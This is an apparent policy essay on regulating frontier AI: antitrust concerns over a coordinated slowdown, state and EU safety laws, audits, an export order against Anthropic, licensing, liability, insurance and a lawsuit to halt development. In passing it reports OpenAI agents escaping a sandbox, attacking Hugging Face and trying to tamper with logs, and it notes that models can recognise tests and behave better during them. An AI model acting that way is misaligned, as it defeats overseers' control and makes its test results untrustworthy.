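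ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported Altman as saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of anything a company can do by itself, such as admitting evaluators, improving its monitoring or delaying a model. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law also allows more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. But sharing a method for testing models is much easier to defend than agreeing on how quickly to improve them, and Altman's point does not remove the antitrust risk of such an agreement.

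Even the public exchange of 12 September led to a lawsuit. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) and do not oppose requests for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They cite both Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

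Four executives praising the same idea in public is much weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a contract would be, but the case may still discourage companies from being more specific. Felstead wants federal agencies to publish guidance on when a safety pause gets the more lenient treatment. He would prefer a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Such a law could also solve the problem in the table. A penalty of 2 for racing would lower the original payoffs of 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, making slowing the better choice whatever the rival did.

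### What has slowed since September

The clearest slowdowns have followed accidents or alarming test results at a single company. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*), and it slowed work on Astra in August. In late September, OpenAI said its agents had escaped from a sandbox again and it was pausing training a second time, Fortune reported. It also postponed its initial public offering beyond 2026 while it worked on safety, which may reduce pressure from investors but does not itself slow research.

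The AI chiefs of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all supported pacing in September, but new models kept coming out. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis said the company's releases were accelerating. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 the same month, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was in public use by then.

Releases are an imperfect measure of development. Much of the work on a model released in November was probably done before Amodei's essay, and a company can release many small improvements while delaying a large one. More direct evidence comes from METR, which found in October that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

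Anthropic may have followed its own proposal despite that finding, because it might otherwise have moved even faster. Altman has defined pacing as progress that is rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", and nobody outside a company can observe how fast it could otherwise have gone. An evaluator could check a narrower promise, such as a minimum interval between large training runs or a fixed period of safety testing before staff use a new model for research. None of the four companies whose leaders endorsed pacing has publicly committed to such a numerical limit.

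## Requiring disclosure, audits, tests and licences

If AI companies will not commit to limits voluntarily, a legislature can impose them on all companies at once. The mildest laws on frontier AI require companies to publish their plans. Stricter laws would require audits, block a model's release until it passed a test, or forbid training without permission. American legislators have so far mostly chosen the milder kind.

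### Published plans and incident reports

Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. Such a company is a "large" developer, with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

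AGORA, a database of AI legislation, has the text of the oldest of these laws, *California SB 53* (2025). Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Such commitments used to be voluntary, but a company that breaks its own framework now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

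But the company still writes the rules it has to obey. California requires it to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and nothing in the law prevented that.

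When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three states require a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The reports are confidential, and California's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027, so the public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies reported in the law's first year.

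The attack on Hugging Face might not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack injured nobody and did little damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to tamper with logs, but lawyers could dispute whether that was enough.

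A short deadline would not have helped much either. OpenAI went public two days after the alert that exposed its agents. The long delay came before the alert. One of the company's teams had seen the forbidden internet access in late May, but the company had not understood what was happening. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly better on this point, because its 72 hours can start when a company learns facts that would support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if it has not yet reached that conclusion.

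A more general objection to these laws is that they concentrate on release, while the danger may arise earlier. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were never meant for the public. The state laws partly address this by requiring large developers to send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company can choose a different schedule, but in New York officials must agree to it. Even the normal interval is long enough that the 54 days between the agents' first forbidden internet access and their exposure could have fallen entirely between two summaries.

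### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act applies its stricter duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The company can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in this category.

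The company must then test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets companies demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice. A company that rejects the code must show the Commission another adequate method. By contrast, the American states mostly require a company to explain how it would assess and reduce risks.

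European law is also weak on internal use. According to the text of the EU AI Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
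| Revenue for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | The Commission can evaluate a model |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
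| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

### One company under four laws

Suppose a company that had revenue of $300 million last year trains a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is just above the American threshold and 12 times the European one.

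In the three states, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish basic facts about the model on release, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework or an audit. The main penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so the company would not face them even if it ignored its own duties. In Europe it has all the duties for systemic risk. Its maximum fine there would be €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its revenue, which is $9 million.

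If its revenue rises to $2 billion, the company becomes a large developer the following year. It must then have a framework in California and New York, send both states summaries about internal use, and file a statement of its ownership and contacts in New York and Illinois. From 2028 Illinois also requires a framework and a yearly audit. The maximum penalty for a single violation is 0.05% of the company's revenue ($1 million) in California and 3% ($60 million) in Europe.

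A rival that trained an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under the three states' laws. Compute measures how much calculation went into training a model, and better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. California's lawmakers anticipated this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

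The thresholds protect small companies, which often complain that they cannot afford the lawyers such laws require. SB 53 applies to a company based on the computing power it has used itself, so a start-up that adapts another developer's open-weight model should not inherit that developer's duties. A developer that trains an open-weight model above the threshold is not exempt, because letting others copy a model counts as deploying it.

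New York's revenue test also exempts a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell from the heavier duties until it has customers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute to train. That test would have covered such a laboratory.

### Independent audits

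Disclosure laws rely on companies to describe themselves accurately, and Illinois is the first state to require an audit by someone outside the company. The requirement is part of SB 315, which passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed the bill in July 2026. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

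The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

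These auditors will have a firmer legal position than the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose access depends on the companies' consent, because a large developer that fails to get an audit breaks the law. But the company chooses its auditor, so it can replace a strict one with a more lenient one the next year. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act" that would address this. The federal government would license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire to audit them (DLA Piper, 2026), and the risk of losing its licence would give an auditor a reason not to be too lenient.

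The Illinois auditor checks whether the company published what it had to and followed its own framework. A company that had promised very little could therefore pass easily, even if its model was unsafe. Audits are most useful when another law sets the standard that the auditor applies.

### Tests and recalls in Europe

Under a compulsory testing law, a company would have to submit a model to tests it did not choose, and a bad result would delay the release. No American law requires this. The European Commission's powers come closer. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. Sorainen (2026) describes the procedural rules for these evaluations, which the Commission adopted in July.

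It is less clear how early the Commission can step in. Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a company could argue that a model still in the research stage falls outside the Act's definition.

The Commission began by sending AI developers formal requests for information. The first went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe. More than 30 developers received requests, which covered safety and copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). On 11 September, after further news about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI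 models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously made this threat in connection with specific incidents. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing, and the Commission has yet to show that it would carry out a recall.

It may also have too few staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the new enforcement team at 38 people, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36. Either figure is little more than one official for each company that received a letter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

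Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog post, according to 高 (2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has since opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. These steps should help, but a regulator that depends on companies to report problems will usually learn of them late.

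Some models can recognise a test and behave better during it, a problem that more staff would not solve. Passing a test is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than failing one is of danger. A testing law has to specify what happens when testers don't trust reassuring results, mainly by assigning the burden of proof.

### The order against Anthropic

The US government has already used an export order to take a frontier model off the market, without any AI law. The order of 12 June 2026 came in a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models.

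The government did not publish the letter or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity the department finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the department had taken a law about transferring sensitive technology and applied it to the mere use of a model.

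The models were offline for less than three weeks. The department never published conditions for their return, so other companies could not learn which safeguards would have satisfied it, and no one outside the government could judge whether the danger had been real. Some people suspected that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security noted that Commerce could end such speculation by explaining the threat, the steps needed to fix it and whether other models had the same weakness.

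The order was also badly matched to the danger. It did not restrict American users, although a jailbreak is just as dangerous in the hands of an American hacker as a foreign one. A company that could reliably check its customers' nationality might have kept selling to Americans.

In an emergency, officials can reasonably keep some details secret, but only for a while. They may be relying on classified information, and publishing the details of a jailbreak would help people use it. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately for a fixed number of days, then require them to justify the suspension to a judge, in private if necessary. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

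### Who may block a model, and on what evidence

Several federal proposals would replace this improvised power with a more regular one. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, a violation that lasted a year could cost a company about $91 million. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs about that much every two days, which suggests that fines of this size would matter less to the largest companies than a power to stop a release.

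Amodei supports such a power. In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that Anthropic had previously backed transparency laws because rules written too early might create paperwork while missing the real dangers. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
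- loss of control
- automated research that could accelerate the other three

The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the government judged from their assessment that a model posed "unacceptable risks", it could block or reverse its release. Amodei added that the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

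A bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress set a much higher bar for blocking a model. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

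After its experience in June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. The word "imminent" is harder to defend. Tests might show that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, even though no amateur is known to be planning it. That risk is serious, but a court might not consider it imminent until after the model's release, when it might be too late. Loss of control is even harder to prove in advance, because the evidence would mostly be test results that both sides could dispute.

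| Rule or proposal | Who can block a model | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No power to block on safety grounds | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | That a restriction or recall is necessary |
| Export order of June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Probably a possible link to weapons of mass destruction, with no public evidence |
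| Amodei's proposal of June 2026 | The government | An unacceptable risk in one of four areas, in light of outside tests |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |

In November, Amodei outlined five principles for federal legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI could improve itself, to prevent complete recursive self-improvement, and would control the overall pace of frontier development. The duties on assessment, auditing and evaluators extend what companies and states have begun to do. The limit on self-improvement is a bigger change because it would have to apply inside the company. A regulator that could only block releases could not enforce it, since a company could let its models build their successors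 for months without releasing anything.

### A licence to train

Licensing would require a company to show that a training run was acceptably safe, instead of the regulator having to prove that the model was dangerous. A company planning a run above a certain level of compute would describe its security, the tests it would carry out along the way and the results that would make it stop. The regulator could approve the plan, attach conditions or refuse.

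New York has created a register of developers that looks a little like a licensing scheme. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers names, addresses and owners, and the law gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois has created a similar register.

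Amodei would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Medicines are a closer comparison for a training licence, because an American drugmaker needs clearance before the first human trial as well as before sale. The company sends the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory results and a plan for the trial, and can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Years later, it must show that the drug is safe and effective before selling it.

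The early clearance required for drugs is the more useful part to copy, because permission before the first risky use matters even more for AI than for medicine. A drug in a locked laboratory cannot hurt anyone outside, but a model can break into another company's systems during training or testing. A 30-day default would also limit the damage a slow regulator could do.

The long approval process before sale is harder to apply to AI. Amodei puts the typical time for a drug at seven to eight years and considers that too slow even for medicines. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of software tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold a year, so a regulator that spent a year on each model would be studying one already far behind the frontier. Recalls are also less effective for AI than for drugs, because nobody can collect every copy of published weights.

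Medicine also has a partial solution for subjects who behave differently when they are being tested. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may report feeling better, so researchers conceal who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. AI evaluators need something similar, such as tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary work. Such tests will get harder to design as models become better at spotting them. If a licensing law required proof that a superintelligence would be safe, and no test could provide it, the law would amount to a ban.

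Regulatory capture is the most common objection to licensing. A licensing office would deal with a handful of very rich applicants and rely on them for technical knowledge, and its staff might hope to work for them later. The companies could encourage rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. When Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, critics suspected him of seeking such rules.

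Capture can also make laws too weak. Anthropic supported all three state laws, and legislators in California and New York noted in the texts that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The laws therefore required little new from the leading companies. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would go further in the companies' favour. If a developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, the bill would protect it from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

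A rule can be good even if companies support it, just as a crash test that carmakers support can save lives. A better check is whether the rule could force its supporters to do something expensive that they would otherwise avoid. A power to refuse a training run is much more likely to do that than a duty to publish a framework. Legislators can reduce the risk that the industry captures its regulator by exempting small developers, requiring published reasons for each decision and limiting officials' moves into the industry. New York makes large developers share the cost of its new office, which still depends on the industry's money, but no company can punish it by withholding a donation.

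### Washington against the states

President Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI at all with an executive order in December 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the federal government needs an act of Congress, a valid regulation or a win in court.

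Supporters of pre-emption reasonably argue that because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice. Fifty different sets of rules would also be hardest on smaller companies, which have fewer lawyers.

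So far, though, the states have mostly copied one another. New York's lawmakers replaced much of their own text with California's, and a company can satisfy the different reporting deadlines by always meeting the shortest. California and Illinois also bar their own cities from regulating frontier developers, which keeps the rules uniform within each state. All three states let companies follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's if officials have recognised it as at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rule to mandate independent audits.

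Anthropic's leaked bill would override some state laws. The company conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The effect of overriding state laws depends on what the federal law requires instead. A bill that required audits of every large developer could replace Illinois's audit law without much loss. But if Congress passed only a national version of California's disclosure rules and barred states from going further, it would abolish the country's only audit requirement for frontier developers before the first audit took place.

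## Using liability, insurance and lawsuits

Liability leaves an AI company free to build what it likes but makes it pay if the result hurts someone. No official has to approve a model in advance or understand it better than the company does. Liability doesn't require a new agency either, because American courts already hear such claims under tort law, which lets people sue over most wrongful injuries other than breaches of contract.

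The prospect of paying for damage should lead a company to do more to prevent it. Suppose a company's agents have a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to other firms, and better monitoring, at a cost of $50 million, would cut that chance to 2%. The monitoring is worth buying because it prevents $80 million of expected damage. A company that had to pay for all the damage would buy it without being told to, whereas one that never paid for damage to others would save $50 million by going without it.

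### What a claimant has to prove

Anyone who sues for compensation must show that the defendant caused an injury that the law recognises. What else they must prove depends on the liability rule that applies.

| Rule | What else the claimant must prove | The Hugging Face attack under this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, and its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier |
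| Strict liability | The activity is one that the law treats as abnormally dangerous | OpenAI's carelessness would not matter, but a court would have to put the testing of such agents in this category |
| Product liability | The product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings | The rule probably would not apply, because OpenAI had not sold the model |

Courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. In the monitoring example, the $50 million cost is less than the $80 million in expected harm, so a company that skipped the monitoring was negligent. But the claimant has to identify the missing precaution, and the company holds most of the evidence. If nobody yet knows a precaution that would work, a company can take every reasonable step, still cause a disaster, and owe no damages for negligence.

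Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it has a reason to ask whether it should run a project at all. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners must pay for injuries even if they took precautions. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that the law reserves this treatment for activities that are uncommon and can create large risks even when done carefully. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so training them is uncommon even though using AI is now as common as email.

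Product liability law fits cases where a chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice. Many American courts expect a claimant who alleges a design defect to describe a safer design that the company could have used, which is difficult when no developer knows how to make a model reliably obey. Product liability also does little about harm from a company's internal use of its models.

### A bill larger than the company

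A company has no more to lose in court than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss is

1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

If the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected bill is

1/1,000 × $100 billion = $0.1 billion

The company therefore faces 1% of the expected loss. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would spare the public $5 billion in expected harm but save the company only $50 million. A company that considered only its legal bill would not buy it. Strict liability makes no difference, because the company's money runs out under any rule. After the worst outcomes, there might also be no court to award damages and nobody to claim them, which would reduce the expected bill to zero.

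Liability works better for disasters of intermediate size. Amodei forecast a hijacked internet and put the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The same company could pay a third of a $300 billion loss, which is enough to make a large safety budget look sensible.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that nobody could collect compensation in the scenarios that account for most of the expected harm. He proposes that courts act earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe. The court would add punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, to charge the company for the larger risk it took. Weil teaches at Touro Law and has mostly worked on climate policy, according to *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). The two fields are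 related because polluters, like AI companies, impose most of the damage they do on other people.

The size of the award depends on how common near misses are. In the example, the company escapes $9.9 billion of the $10 billion expected loss. If q is the chance of a near miss that ends in court, the punitive award D has to be

D = $9.9 billion / q

If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the award is $99 billion, which the company can just about pay. If the chance is 1%, the award is $990 billion, and the company is bankrupt again. The plan therefore works in this example only if near misses are about 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, and it would not work at all for a danger that gave no warning.

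Courts would also have to recognise a near miss, which could be hard. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, but the damage was small, and a jury would have to estimate how likely the same conduct had been to end in catastrophe. The forecasting tournaments' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, and the highest would lead to punitive damages 35 times as large as the lowest.

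Weil wrote in an online discussion that punitive damages should apply only where the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the larger one, which helps with some of these cases. A chatbot's bad tax advice would not qualify, but agents breaking out of a sandbox might. He also concedes that companies could respond by eliminating warning shots without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. For example, they could train agents to avoid the kinds of break-in that lead to lawsuits without fixing the underlying misalignment.

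Very large penalties for near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic found its own intrusions by searching old test records, and it might have hesitated to search if each discovery could have cost it billions. A law with such penalties would need to require companies to search for incidents, or greatly reduce the penalties for those that report their own.

American law is a long way from what Weil wants. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two main shortcomings: claimants must prove negligence, and the law greatly restricts punitive damages. Some of the limits on punitive damages are constitutional. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If Hugging Face proved $5 million of damage, that guideline would allow less than $50 million in punitive damages,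 about 0.05% of the $99 billion in the example. The court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant might have caused, and in 1993 it upheld an award of $10 million in a case with only $19,000 of actual damage. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, who would include nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance

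Weil would also require AI companies to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. He discussed this combination in a February 2026 talk listed by Harvard College (2026).

An insurance premium makes a company pay for part of its risk before anything goes wrong. Insurers can inspect a company's security, charge less for better safeguards or refuse to cover a project. If the law required insurance for training, a refusal would stop the project, much as a licensing office could. Unlike an official, an insurer would lose its own money by approving a reckless company.

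But an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy. Adding $100 billion of cover in the example would raise the expected payment from 1% to 2% of the expected loss. Reaching 10% would take $900 billion of cover, and all American property and casualty insurers together had only a little over $1 trillion in surplus capital at the end of 2024. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the opening document in a lawsuit against Anthropic and four of its rivals, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing of 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

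Coverage is hard to price even for amounts insurers could afford to pay. Insurers set car premiums using data from millions of past accidents, but there has been no AI catastrophe. For a policy that paid $10 billion if one happened by 2030, the forecasters' range implies a fair premium of between $1 million and $35 million, before the insurer adds anything for its own uncertainty. Many insurers prefer not to estimate this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

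Insurance is possible even without a long record of accidents. Commercial nuclear power had almost none in 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Each American nuclear site now has to buy $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to a combined total of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give every frontier developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. Insurers could base premiums on inspections and known weaknesses without knowing the exact chance of disaster. However, the nuclear scheme also caps what the industry has to pay, and a similar cap for AI would leave the largest losses with the public.

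The two parts of Weil's plan can also conflict. California does not let insurers cover a company's punitive damages, so a company there would have to pay the $99 billion itself unless the legislature changed the rule.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that companies create risks for other people. He is right about the problem, and for harms that a company and its insurer can afford, liability may work better than a rulebook because it rewards precautions that no regulator has thought of. But it is a poor centrepiece for preventing extinction, because it would depend on frequent warnings, enormous awards and courts willing to make them, none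 of which a regulator would need if it had the power to refuse a training run.

### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, rather than money. The suit therefore doesn't depend on whether the companies have enough assets to pay damages, and the court could act before a catastrophe.

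The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, which the complaint defines as AI that at least equals people in most mental tasks
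- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Hacking is the strongest claim because state and federal laws already forbid unauthorised access to computers, whereas no statute forbids building superintelligence. The companies will say that they never intended the unauthorised access. The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems.

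According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would bar the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. It would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The companies could keep selling their existing products.

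Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Musk's remark that AI could bring "civilization destruction". It also cites Zuckerberg's concern about keeping human control over superintelligence, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Courts generally allow a claimant to use a defendant's statements as evidence, and these warnings make it hard for the companies to say that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

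The warnings are weaker evidence of what any company has done. Altman's remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, before OpenAI had built anything. A chief executive can believe both that AI is dangerous in general and that the company's next model is safe. Using warnings this way also gives companies a reason to say little about their risks, since their opponents would then have less to quote. Anthropic's statement about insurance appeared in a filing in which the law requires companies to disclose their risks.

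No defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled when Bot Mutiny reported on the case the day after the filing. Meta declined to comment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

### How the companies could answer

The companies will probably first challenge the four groups' standing, meaning their right to bring the case. Since 2004 a private claimant under California's unfair competition law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI. That may be enough, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on the grounds that it had spent staff time countering one of Aetna's policies, separately from the lawsuit. The companies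 can still argue that some of these groups exist to campaign against AI and so diverted nothing.

Causation is harder for the groups to prove because, although they can link particular break-ins to particular companies, they want to stop models that do not exist yet. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this injunction much weaker. He points out that the complaint tends to equate an incomplete understanding of AI with an inability to control it, although people manage the risks of aircraft and medicines without being able to predict everything about them. The five companies also have different records, and each can argue that it should not have to stop because of a rival's agents.

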